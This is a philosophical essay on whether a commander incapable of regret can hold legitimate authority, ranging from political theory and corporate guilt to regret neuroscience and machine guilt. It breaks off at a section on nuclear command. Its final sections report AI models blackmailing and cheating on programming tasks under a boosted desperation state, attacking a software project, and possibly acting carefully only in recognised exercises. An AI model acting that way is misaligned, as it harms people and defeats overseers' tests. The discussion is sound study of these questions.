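The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that even a known record of good judgement would not be enough to give someone authority. In an exchange at Cato Unbound (2006), he and the economist Bryan Caplan debated whether people who understand economics should have more political power. Estlund accused defenders of this idea of an "expert/boss fallacy" and answered them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend on whether Catholicism is true. Estlund does not deny that there can be legitimate bosses, only that "because I know best" makes them legitimate.

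In Estlund's view, expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, where reasonable people may be mistaken but are not crazy or vicious. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion when he compared economists with other people. Estlund replied that researchers know to control for those things only because of past experience, and that educated people might share some other bias that nobody has thought to look for. Soldiers could reasonably raise the same objection to a commander who cannot regret. Even if her record is good on everything the army has learned to measure, they may suspect that her inability to regret comes with some other fault that the army doesn't measure.

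In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan said that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected Estlund of coming close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan's comparison is most persuasive in emergencies. If a ship is sinking and one passenger knows how to launch the lifeboats, the others should probably do as she says without first finding a test of expertise that every reasonable passenger would accept.

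Raz could also say that he never thought knowing best was enough. A sergeant may be a better tactician than her captain, but if half the unit follows her and half follows the captain, they will all be worse off. Raz thinks the ability to coordinate people is a major part of what makes political authorities legitimate, and the sergeant doesn't have it. He also answers Darwall by separating the power to impose duties from a right to rule. The twelve might therefore have a duty to hold the bridge without owing it to their commander. In the same article, Raz considers whether authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent. On Kirby's reading, he thinks consent can at most make an authority legitimate when it would otherwise only just fall short.

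The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives an example that is harder for Raz to answer. George hates the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they could find, which will slow production. By following their orders he acts better on his own reasons, so the Nazis seem to pass Raz's test. But it would be perverse to conclude that they have authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a fix for the test by Nathan Adams, who thinks an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with being able to change what other people have reason to do.

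Adams's condition might require a commander to be capable of regret. A commander who cannot regret could still recognise her responsibility if that means knowing that she owes the twelve careful thought and perhaps an explanation. She could not if she must also feel the weight of it. But George's case doesn't support this more demanding version. The Nazis lack authority over him because of what they are trying to do, and they would still lack it if they felt dreadful about it.

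Two other writers argue against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's test. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for its subjects' failings, and so is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't expose them to very similar problems. Frightened soldiers tend to give their own lives too much weight, but a commander who gave those lives too little would replace one distortion with a similar one. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that who decides can change which options are available, so a mediocre choice from a good set may be better than the best choice from a poor one. Soldiers who trust their commander may attempt things that others would refuse, so an officer who is right 80 times in 100 might achieve more than one who is right 90 times but whom nobody wants to follow.

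### Obeying the office

Most soldiers obey their commander because the army put her in charge, without ever comparing her record with their own. Weber called this legal-rational authority and contrasted it with authority that comes from tradition or from a leader's charisma. Under legal-rational authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an officer only because the rules give her the post and only within its limits. Weber was describing what people believe makes their rulers legitimate, so his account doesn't show that the belief is true.

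An official who cannot regret would suit Weber's bureaucracy well. He thought bureaucracies worked best when they kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. He also thought a good civil servant carries out an order he disagrees with as if it agreed with his own convictions. But Weber expected political leaders to follow his ethic of responsibility instead. A military commander is partly an official and partly a leader. She covers the withdrawal on her superiors' orders, but she chooses the twelve herself.

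Locke had earlier explained why a military office could include a power of life and death without giving its holder power over everything else. A sergeant, he wrote, can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but cannot order him to hand over a penny of his money. The army exists to preserve the rest of the community, and only the first order serves that purpose. On this account, the sergeant's authority doesn't depend on his feelings, so a sergeant who felt nothing would have as much right to send his men forward as one who wept for them.

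Locke traced the authority of offices back to consent. Volunteers consent to obey whoever the army appoints, though they might complain if it appointed something they could not have expected when they signed up. Conscripts are more like the man in Hume's example who is carried onto a ship while unable to resist. He can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea, so Hume thought it absurd to say that he consents to the captain's authority by staying on board. If consent is necessary, the conscripts at the bridge have no duty to obey their commander, whether or not that commander can feel regret.

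In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund tried to get around the problem of missing consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells passengers how to help the injured, but one of them refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so the passenger is bound as if he had agreed. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that this idea can establish the authority of states, but the idea is more plausible for a single emergency. It also means that the commander's character might matter. If an equally competent officer who could regret were available, the twelve might do nothing wrong by refusing to accept the one who could not. If the unregretting officer were the only one left, a refusal would be harder to justify.

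Christiano gives consent a smaller part. He argues that when people disagree about how to run the society they share, a democratic vote publicly treats them all as equals, and those who then disobey claim more say than everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this kind of theory gives authority in its own right only to the democratic assembly, while the executive has authority as the assembly's instrument. An army would also have authority only as an instrument of the assembly. If a parliament lawfully decided to appoint commanders who cannot regret, a soldier who rejected them on principle would be putting his own judgement above that of his fellow citizens. He could still object that parliament had chosen a bad instrument and campaign to change the law. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test cannot explain this sort of authority, because the test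 measures only how well people do by obeying.

A democratic decision loses its authority if it denies some citizens' basic equality, so no parliament could authorise a commander to use one ethnic group for all the dangerous work. She might do this out of prejudice, which people capable of regret can also have, or because she was minimising some harm and had not noticed who suffered it.

### Arbitrary power

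Philip Pettit's theory of freedom seems to count most strongly against requiring that those who command be able to regret. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. Power is arbitrary when its holder can interfere at will, without being forced to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master may never give a cruel order, but who still depends on the master's mood.

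A commander's conscience protects her soldiers a little like a master's kindness protects his slaves. If guilt is the only thing that stops her from wasting their lives, they depend on her continuing to feel it. Pettit wants protection that does not depend on anyone's good will, such as rules about what she may order, a way to challenge her decisions and a procedure for removing her. On this view, soldiers are freer under a commander who feels no regret but faces effective checks than under a remorseful one who faces none.

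A commander who cannot feel regret could certainly hold an office on those terms. She needs no feelings to be appointed or removed. To be open to challenge, she must be able to recognise a good objection and change the order because of it. If she cannot judge any past order to have been mistaken, she will reject every challenge, and the procedure will be a sham. But if she can make that judgement without pain, she might accept criticism more easily than an officer who finds it humiliating.

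In battle, though, checks work badly. The twelve cannot appeal while the enemy is crossing the river, and most of them won't be alive to complain afterwards. Their only real protection comes from rules made earlier and from what other people do about their deaths later. The commander will still have some discretion, and Pettit's theory gives no reason to be indifferent about how the commander uses it. Pettit holds that a good character cannot make unchecked power legitimate, but someone could accept this and still want commanders to have consciences.

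### Orders from states and corporations

States are unfeeling agents that already send people to their deaths. They declare war, conscript people and set the aims for which those people will die. Corporations seldom have such power, but mining and shipping companies give dangerous orders too. If only an agent that can regret has the right to command, then either states can regret, or somebody regrets on their behalf, or no state has ever had the right to command soldiers. Anarchists would accept the last conclusion for other reasons, but most people who want commanders to feel guilt would reject it.

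In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit reject the sceptical view that "the state" is just a name for various officials and so doesn't really command anyone. They argue that an organised group can be an agent with judgements and aims of its own, partly because its judgements cannot always match those of its members. For example, a war cabinet of three might order the defence of a bridge only if the bridge is vital and twelve soldiers can hold it.

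| | Is the bridge vital? | Can twelve hold it? | Give the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the cabinet votes on each reason and then acts on the results, it will give the order, although two of its three members think that it shouldn't. List and Pettit think that a group like this can also be responsible for what it does if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge what is at stake, and has control over what it chooses. Feeling is not among these conditions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues more briefly that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable, which roughly means that people can reason with them and hold them to what they say.

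Some groups may fail the second condition. Piovarchy observes that certain group agents seem unable to respond to particular kinds of reasons. For example, an army whose planning staff never saw casualty figures might plan intelligently about terrain and fuel but be unable to take a soldier's death into account. This is a defect in how the army shares information, and it could correct it by sending the figures to its planners.

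The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall thinks that better organisation could never make a corporation blameworthy. She accepts for the sake of argument that corporations are moral agents, but argues that only a being that can feel guilt is a fit target of blame, and that corporations have no feelings. In *The Unemotional Corporation* (INSEAD Knowledge), she also argues that telling right from wrong requires emotion, because people judge an act partly by imagining what it would be like to suffer it. Shoemaker (2019) holds the related view that corporations can be blameworthy but lack the capacities that would make angry blame appropriate.

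Sepinwall wants corporations to face consequences. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she said that the law may punish a corporation, but not an innocent human adult, purely as a deterrent. She would blame senior managers, even those not personally at fault, because they share responsibility for what the organisation does.

Sepinwall also suggests that an agent without empathy should have only an advisory role in choosing who governs. She was talking about corporate money in elections, but an army could similarly let a commander without feelings recommend orders that a human officer would then have to give. This seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't follow that a state's orders lack authority because the state cannot feel. Sepinwall calls the debate about whether corporations are persons a red herring, since corporations may have rights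 that protect their members' interests whether or not they are persons. A state's right to command might likewise depend on what it does for its citizens.

### Corporate guilt

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) accept that full moral agents may need a capacity for guilt, and argue that some organisations, including governments and branches of the military, have something close enough. They first list what guilt does in people. A person who feels guilt believes that she is to blame, keeps her attention on it, accepts reproach, compensates the victims and changes her ways. She does this because she was at fault, not just to improve her reputation. They then look for the same pattern in an imaginary chemical company called Acme.

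A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. After a quick investigation, Acme's board votes that the company is responsible. Acme's policy is to make amends for harm it has caused, so it reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive clean-up. Some staff become more careful without anyone telling them to, and the habit spreads. Later Acme discovers that the competitor caused the pollution, and it withdraws its apologies.

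All this could happen while every employee privately thought Acme was innocent. Board members are supposed to vote according to the company's commitments and evidence, and the rest of the staff carry out the decision because it is their job. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the guilt, or its equivalent, belongs to Acme. As LeBar (2019) stresses, they need this conclusion because they have to show that the collective itself, not merely its members, has the capacities of a moral agent.

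Someone who is angry with Acme may want it to suffer. Björnsson and Hess reply that when an organisation changes its values, the new values conflict with its old habits and commitments, and that this conflict is disruptive and something the organisation wants to avoid. They think this can satisfy people's desire for retribution just as well as pain can. I find this unconvincing, because an organisation with deeply rooted bad habits would suffer great disruption, while one that reformed quickly and thoroughly would suffer very little. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on this reply. They have shown how an organisation could do most of what people want from guilt, although they claim only that anyone who accepts that corporations have beliefs and aims should accept this too.

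An army could follow Acme's pattern after the battle at the bridge by holding an inquiry, admitting what it got wrong, paying pensions and rewriting its manuals. This would be functional regret by an institution. If functional regret is enough for a state to have legitimate authority, a defender of the guilt requirement needs to explain why it would not be enough for an individual commander.

### Regret supplied by the members

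The obvious explanation is that a state is made up of people who can feel regret. Ministers lose sleep over their decisions, officers write to the families, and perhaps their regret counts as the state's. An isolated commander who cannot regret has no one else whose regret could count as hers.

But the people who regret an order may not be the ones who decided on it. In the war cabinet, Ben and Carla may grieve for the twelve, but neither thought the order was right. Ann did, and she might be comfortable with it. In larger organisations, each person may regret only a small contribution, such as drafting a memo, and perhaps nobody regrets the order as a whole. Regret may also come long after the decision. In 2006 the British Parliament pardoned more than three hundred soldiers whom the army had shot for desertion and similar offences during the First World War. By then, all the generals who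 had confirmed the sentences were dead.

The pardons show a state correcting itself long after anyone could feel guilty of the original act, but they followed years of campaigning by relatives who still cared about it. So people's feelings may be necessary to make an institution admit a wrong, even if those who gave the order feel nothing. This requirement is weaker than the one defenders of guilt usually propose, and an unregretting commander could meet it, because she too would serve with colleagues who grieve and under ministers who might be troubled by her decisions.

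A defender of the regret requirement could insist only that at least one person who approved the order be capable of regretting it. Most states would pass this test, and so would a general incapable of regret if a minister had approved the operation. But the test would then apply to the chain of command and wouldn't establish whether a particular commander has a right to be obeyed.

### Machines in the civil service

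Governments are already introducing AI into organisations built on Weber's model. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) think that AI can continue the work of earlier computer systems by making decisions more orderly and easier to trace. But they warn against "ethics sinks", where responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent. They recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that users can check that a system works. They would also keep AI out of places where it would damage a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

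Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy depends on its members responding to rewards and penalties. Humans respond partly because they can suffer, but the bureaucracy needs only the response. Designers can make an AI system respond to incentives too, but somebody can just as easily switch the response off or erase the memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson reject machines as officials for this reason, not because machines lack regret. If the standard is a reliable response to incentives, a human psychopath who wants a promotion might be an acceptable official. A machine whose aversions nobody could alter would come closer to meeting that standard, though Schmitz and Bryson would still object that a government dependent on a few such systems would lose the variety of moral outlooks it needs.

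They propose treating AI like a bureaucracy's files and procedures, which increase what officials can do but are not responsible for anything. They therefore disagree with Björnsson and Hess. If an institution's structure is only infrastructure, then human beings give the state's orders, and the state is not an example of an unfeeling commander. But if the structure can make the institution an agent, people have been taking orders from unfeeling agents for centuries. The war cabinet example seems to support the second view, since the cabinet gave an order that most of its members opposed. But human beings had to adopt the voting rule and agree to act on the result, so a defender of the first view could blame them for that.

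Checking that a system works may also be harder in war than in an office. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of software that finds disputed points in two documents. An official can check the results by reading the documents. After the battle at the bridge, nobody can rerun the withdrawal without the twelve to find out whether the four hundred would have escaped anyway.

Their argument about variety also applies to armies. They draw on Bernardo Zacka, who studied officials who deal directly with the public and found value in their having different moral dispositions. Some are strict and others lenient, and they correct one another, which systems that are all alike could not do. Imagine a hundred units whose human commanders each go wrong one day in five, independently. On a typical day about twenty units will be in trouble, and the other eighty can help them. Now suppose a single system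 commands all hundred units and goes wrong only one day in ten, but makes the same mistake everywhere. It will make half as many mistakes in total, but when it makes one, all hundred units will be in trouble and none will be able to help the others.

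## Whether anything other than feeling can do the work of regret

A system that makes the same mistake in a hundred units could also stop making it in all of them at once, if something in the system registers the mistake and changes what it does next. In people, regret often does this. It makes them recognize that they caused a loss and choose differently next time. It also prompts them to repair the damage and shows others that they take what happened seriously. Functional regret would do all of this whether or not the agent felt anything.

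Much of the evidence about people comes from gambling experiments, where the most anyone can lose is money. These experiments are very different from the bridge case, but they let researchers measure separately what people feel after a bad choice and what they do about it.

### Gamblers with brain injuries

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. On each turn, players chose between two wheels of fortune, which could win or lose them 50 or 200 units of money. Sometimes they saw only their own wheel's result, and sometimes they also saw what the other wheel would have paid. Then they rated their feelings from -50 to +50.

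Healthy players felt bad about losing 50 if the other wheel would have won them 200, but hardly minded the same loss if it would have lost them 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy when they had missed a bigger one. The patients liked winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt, even though the experimenter checked each time that they had taken in both results. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted much like the healthy players.

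The researchers also calculated how much regret each wheel might cause. Suppose wheel A pays +50 or -200, and wheel B pays +200 or -50. The worst outcome for someone who picks A is to lose 200 while B wins 200, a gap of 400. For someone who picks B, it is to lose 50 while A wins 50, a gap of 100. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference of 300 would multiply a healthy player's odds of picking B by about eleven, on top of any effect of the wheels' average payoffs. For the patients, the odds would less than double, and that small effect could easily have been chance.

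Healthy players gained 367 on average, and the patients lost 110. This doesn't prove that regret helps people choose well, because the researchers had arranged the game so that the wheel with the higher expected value (its average payoff, given the odds) won less often than the other. They did this to make sure that people had something to regret. The patients chose by expected value alone, as textbook decision theory recommends, and might have done well in a differently arranged game.

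In *What might have been?*, Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2014) gave a similar task to 26 healthy people and 18 patients, and some of their results were nearly the reverse. Seven patients with damage to the middle of the lower frontal lobes reported regret normally but tended to make worse choices. Six others with damage further to the side tended to choose well, although their feelings were not affected by what the other gamble would have paid. Levens and colleagues suggest that the middle region links choices to the emotions people expect, while the outer region produces the emotions they feel afterward.

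The groups are tiny, and the researchers say their design suited the study of emotions better than the study of learning. The six patients may therefore show only that people can choose well without feeling a pang after each bad result. All six had grown up with undamaged brains, so they don't show that someone who had never felt such pangs could have learned to choose well.

Bault, di Pellegrino and colleagues later tried to settle the disagreement in *Dissociation between Private and Social Counterfactual Value Signals Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. They tested ten patients with injuries to that region, seven with injuries outside the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people. When the ten played alone, the result of the lottery they had not chosen hardly affected their feelings, as in the first experiment. But they still tended to avoid choices that could lead to regret, roughly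 a third as strongly as healthy people did. And if another player had picked the better lottery, they minded as much as the other participants did. A general with this kind of injury might feel little about a plan she had rejected until a rival succeeded with it.

### Knowing whose decision it was

Regret requires people to register that they caused a loss, not just that it happened. In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues separated the two by scanning the brains of 15 healthy volunteers over 192 rounds of gambling. The volunteers chose a gamble in half the rounds, and in the other half they had to press the button for one the computer had picked. Their hearts beat faster when they chose. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, differed between wins and losses only in the rounds where they chose.

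When the volunteers had chosen for themselves and could see what they had missed, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the difference between what they got and what they could have had. As the session went on, they made more choices that avoided regret. Parts of the same circuit, along with the amygdala, became active again just before they chose, as if they were feeling some regret in advance.

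This is good evidence that the brain processes involved in regret help healthy people correct themselves, but weaker evidence that the painful feeling is what helps. The volunteers rated their emotions only in a practice session before the scan, and the brain activity could reflect a comparison between two payoffs that happens to be painful. If so, another agent might make the same comparison without feeling pain.

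People can remember the facts of a choice without feeling regret. In one experiment in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, 60 children chose between boxes of tokens, and the researchers asked them the next day what had been in each. Nine gave a wrong answer to one of the questions, and six of those nine had felt regret. The children who hadn't felt regret were no worse at remembering what they had missed.

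A machine could easily keep such a record, including whether it chose a route or a general imposed it. But the record would have to affect what the machine did. If the machine had chosen a bad route, it should look for a fault in its planning. If the general had chosen it, the machine might instead question his next order. And if, like Williams's lorry driver, it had killed someone through no fault of its own, it might have nothing to correct but still have a reason to contact the family.

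### Regret that changes nothing

People with strong psychopathic traits seem to have a different problem from the patients who felt no regret. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers et al., 2016) found that people with these traits reported at least as much regret as others after missing a better result, but did not use the prospect of regret to guide their next choice.

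The 62 participants were men with a history of risky behaviour such as gambling, drug use or crime, and more than half had been in prison. According to VICE, the men chose between two wheels in a game. One gave an even chance of winning or losing the same number of points. The other gave a 75 per cent chance of winning points and a 25 per cent chance of losing three times as many. The men said how they felt about the result before and after learning what the other wheel would have given them.

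On that description, both wheels averaged zero points, since three wins on the second would cancel out one loss. A player who cared only about his average score had no reason to prefer either, but one who wanted to avoid regret had a reason to choose the safer wheel. Men with stronger psychopathic traits tended to pick the riskier one anyway. This didn't lower their score on average, so the game alone doesn't show that they decided badly. More worryingly, men who made less effort to avoid regret had been to prison more often, whereas how bad they felt afterwards did not predict this.

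In Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), Joshua Buckholtz, one of the researchers, explains the result by dividing regret into two parts. Retrospective regret is the bad feeling people have after learning that another choice would have turned out better. Prospective regret is their prediction, before choosing, of how bad they will feel. He describes psychopathy as something like "a blindness to future regret". The men could feel regret about the last spin, but they did not use it to anticipate regret about the next one.

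A commander could feel regret without being guided by it. She might be wretched after losing twelve soldiers at a useless bridge and then send twelve more to the next one. Those twelve would be safer with a commander who felt nothing but had learned to check whether the enemy was coming. Anyone who wants commanders to feel regret because it makes them careful needs them to be able to predict what their orders will lead to, and the feeling is at best a sign of that ability.

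The men in the experiment regretted losing their own points, which doesn't show that psychopaths care about the people they hurt. "Regret is self-focused, whereas remorse involves another," Arielle Baskin-Sommers told Hathaway (2016), in *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions—but don't learn from them*. She thinks that a lack of remorse for harming others is still a hallmark of psychopathy, but hopes that a strategy built on the regret psychopaths do feel could make them less likely to reoffend.

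Hughes, Dolan and Stout, by contrast, report in *Regret in the context of unobtained rewards in criminal offenders* that 60 prisoners felt less regret than 20 people outside prison during a simulated gambling task. The two findings may be compatible, since prisoners differ from other people in many ways besides psychopathy, and prison itself might dull a person's reaction to losing a game.

Both experiments also rely on what people say they feel, and people can describe a feeling correctly without having it. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* raises this possibility about patients with a dementia that damages emotional processing. They answered questions about regret much as other people did, but their unusual choices suggested that they might not anticipate it. Perhaps they still knew what regret was and when people ought to feel it,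 as a psychopath might after years of observing other people.

Even people who act on their regret may not act well. *Once bitten, twice shy* reports the common assumption that regret, though painful, helps people make better decisions, but its subtitle refers to "non-adaptive choice switching", in which people abandon an option they would have done better to keep. Others get no apparent benefit from their regret, such as the 121 people with chronic pain who completed sentences beginning "if only" in a study included in the review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*.

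### Regret as a number

In learning theory, "regret" is a quantity that can be calculated without anyone feeling it. An agent chooses repeatedly from the same options, and its regret is the total payoff it would have got by always using the best single option, minus the total payoff it actually got. If a commander sends ten supply lorries a day by one of three routes, and later finds out how many would have got through on each, the regret is the number that would have got through had the commander used the best single route every day, minus the number that did.

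| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| Valley road | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| Mountain road | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| Route taken | Valley: 6 | Coast: 4 | Mountain: 7 | Coast: 7 | 24 |

The commander delivered 24 lorries and would have delivered 28 by the coast road, so her regret is 4. With perfect foresight she could have delivered 33 by changing routes each day, but the usual measure doesn't compare her with that result.

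A program can use the same quantity to choose routes. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simple way of doing this, called regret matching, in 2000. After each day, the program calculates for each route how many more lorries it would have delivered than the route taken, and adds the difference to its score, or subtracts it if the route would have delivered fewer. The next day, the program picks at random among the routes with positive scores, with each route's probability proportional to its score.

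The choices in the table could have come from this rule. On day 1 every score is zero, so the program picks a route at random, the valley road. The coast road would have delivered three more lorries and the mountain road no more, so on day 2 the program is certain to take the coast road. That day the valley road would have delivered five more lorries and the mountain road two more, which brings the scores to 3 for the coast, 5 for the valley and 2 for the mountain. The chances on day 3 are therefore 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and the program happens to take the mountain road.

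Because of one bad day, the program favours the valley road, although the coast road does better over the four days. A person who felt regret might make the same mistake. But in the long run, the program's average regret per day shrinks towards zero, whatever the enemy does. Poker programs that have beaten professional players use a rule developed from this one.

Needing a long run to learn is a serious limitation in war. With three routes and ten lorries, the standard guarantee is that after 400 days the program's expected regret will average no more than about 0.9 lorries a day. After four days, the guarantee allows almost nine lorries a day out of ten, which is practically no guarantee. A commander may have to hold only one bridge in her career, so she can't learn from hundreds of failures. People can sometimes learn from one disaster, or from imagining one. A machine would need another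 way to learn from so few cases, such as practising in simulations, and it would then learn only what the simulations got right.

Regret matching captures something important because it compares what happened with what would have happened under another choice, and the comparison changes what the program does next. The patients in the first gambling experiment saw the same kind of information but apparently could not use it this way.

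But the measure leaves out most of what a human commander would regret about these four days. Day 2 was the worst, with six lorries lost, but it adds nothing to her measured regret, because she took the coast road, which is the standard of comparison. Her regret of 4 comes entirely from days 1 and 3. The deaths at the bridge would also add nothing if holding it was the best option.

The measure also doesn't depend on whose loss it was or who made the decision. It would be the same if the lost lorries were empty, or if all the dead drivers came from one company that the commander disliked. It would still be 4 if a general had dictated all four routes, although Coricelli's volunteers reacted quite differently when the computer chose for them.

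A designer could fix some of this by counting drivers instead of lorries, keeping a separate tally of unavoidable deaths, or adding a penalty for sending the same company twice. Each fix makes the program respond to something a decent commander would care about. But a larger penalty only counts more heavily against an option. If the commander had told the drivers the road was clear when she knew it wasn't, the survivors would have a complaint against her even if the lie had saved lives, and no number in the table represents that complaint.

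Even in a language model, low regret in this sense is no sign of feeling. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Chanwoo Park and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4 often kept their regret low over repeated choices but failed to in some simple cases. A model that did badly on this test would have high measured regret but might not feel bad about its choices.

### Machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley proposes "machine guilt", a state that would respond to wrongs as well as poor results. The robot must be able to represent that it did the wrong thing and how serious the wrong was. These representations must then change how it morally rates the actions open to it in future.

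Suppose a planning system tells drivers that the coast road is clear when it has reports of an ambush there. Officers later tell the system that deceiving the drivers was wrong. A system with machine guilt would record the deception as a serious wrong, become less willing to deceive drivers again, and tell the officers about the change. Cogley doesn't require such a system to feel pain or be conscious. He points out that people can have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness, and thinks engineers could likewise build the useful part of guilt without the part that hurts.

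He wants machine guilt because rules can't cover every case. Even supermarket self-checkout machines need a person nearby for unusual cases, and battles are less predictable. A robot working among people will sometimes do wrong in ways its designers didn't foresee, and people's objections are one of the main ways to find out. Ronald Arkin's simulated guilt, by contrast, makes a robot less dangerous for a while but doesn't change its criteria for what counts as wrong.

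A sceptic could say that this is only training. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers a military drone that gets better at not killing medics and reporters because its training rewards it for sparing them. Lu argues that the drone is only learning to earn points, and that to reflect morally it would have to examine its own moral framework and revise it if it found an inconsistency. A robot that accepted whatever scores people gave it would have machine guilt on Cogley's definition, but it would not be reflecting in Lu's sense.

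Where the robot's standards came from probably matters less than what it can do with them. Children also learn what to feel guilty about partly through praise and scolding, and their guilt as adults isn't fake. But most adults can apply a lesson to a very different case and can tell when an accusation is unfair. A robot that could not recognize an unfair accusation would be easy to corrupt. An officer could scold it each time it refused an unlawful order, until its machine guilt had taught it to obey. Lu's requirement would offer some protection, because a system that checked its principles for consistency might notice that it had started treating the killing of prisoners as acceptable.

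Lu defines reflection by what a system can do and leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires experience. That question matters for blame and punishment, but a system could stop lying to drivers without an answer to it.

Machine guilt as Cogley defines it would correct the robot but might not help anyone it had harmed. To help them, the system would also need a record of whom it had wronged and the aim of making it up to them. The imaginary company Acme did this through a policy of making amends. Pension schemes already pay widows by rules that require no feeling, and an army could give a planning system a policy like Acme's.

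Guilt does seem to be connected with how fairly people treat others. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* describes a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. People with more psychopathic traits said they would feel less guilty about returning less (r = -0.33). The correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in guilt, and there was no reliable link when psychopathy was measured with a second questionnaire. Many people presumably return the money because they think they owe it.

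Feeling may be harder to replace when nobody has said what is owed. A policy covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. A guilty officer might lie awake and realise that she had never told the replacement drivers about the ambush, or that one family had heard the news from a journalist. A machine could search for such omissions without feeling guilt, but someone would have to give it a broad enough idea of harm to find them.

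### Emotion-like states in language models

An officer whose voice breaks with regret whenever she talks about the bridge also gives her soldiers some evidence of how she will treat them, partly because most people find that hard to fake. A language model's apology is much weaker evidence, because models learn from human writing, which is full of apologies, and can write a good one whatever is going on inside them.

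In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard human anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score rose from about 31 to 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, and fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. So what a model has just read can shift its answers as experiences shift people's. But a model that was only continuing the text in a suitable tone would produce the same scores.

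Looking inside the models gives better evidence. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time. Its reports about itself therefore had some basis in its internal processing, but an army could hardly rely on them when they failed so often.

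In April 2026 Anthropic reported finding patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. The patterns were active in situations where a person might feel the emotion, and they affected the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. In some cases its writing stayed composed even as it cheated more.

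In one respect this is stronger evidence than a brain scan, because the researchers changed the pattern and watched the behaviour change, whereas Coricelli's team could only observe which regions were active. It shows that a model can have states that affect its behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, but not that the model feels desperate. When a volunteer's orbitofrontal cortex becomes active, scientists infer that he feels regret because people with similar brains say that they do, and because each of us knows from experience what they mean. Scientists have no such basis for interpreting a language model, and Anthropic did not claim that Claude feels anything.

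A state that resembles an emotion does not necessarily serve the purpose of regret either, since desperation made the model behave worse. Judgement may not be enough either. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that a model often called an attack on a software project harmful when asked separately, but that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often in a test. A commander like that could answer questions about the ethics of sacrifice correctly and still waste the lives of the twelve.

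Soldiers would therefore do better to judge a machine by its later decisions than by its apologies. After the battle, officers could give the corrected system the same maps and intelligence and see whether it would still order twelve people to hold the bridge. They could then change the details to check that it had learned more than to avoid that one bridge. Nobody can do this with a human commander, who remembers the first battle. But the officers would have to make sure that the system couldn't tell the exercise from a real war, since it might otherwise be careful only in exercises.

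## Whether the capacity for regret restrains the abuse of power

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, worried that a president might start a nuclear war as if it were an exercise. Rivka Galchen recounts in *The New Yorker* that he worked on the Camp David Accords and advised both sides during the Iran hostage crisis. In a 1981 essay, Fisher imagined a president at a staff meeting approving "SIOP Plan One", a nuclear attack plan, and telling somebody to communicate "the Alpha line XYZ". He wrote that such jargon "holds what is involved at a distance" (reprinted in Boing Boing's *Proposal from 1981*, 2018).

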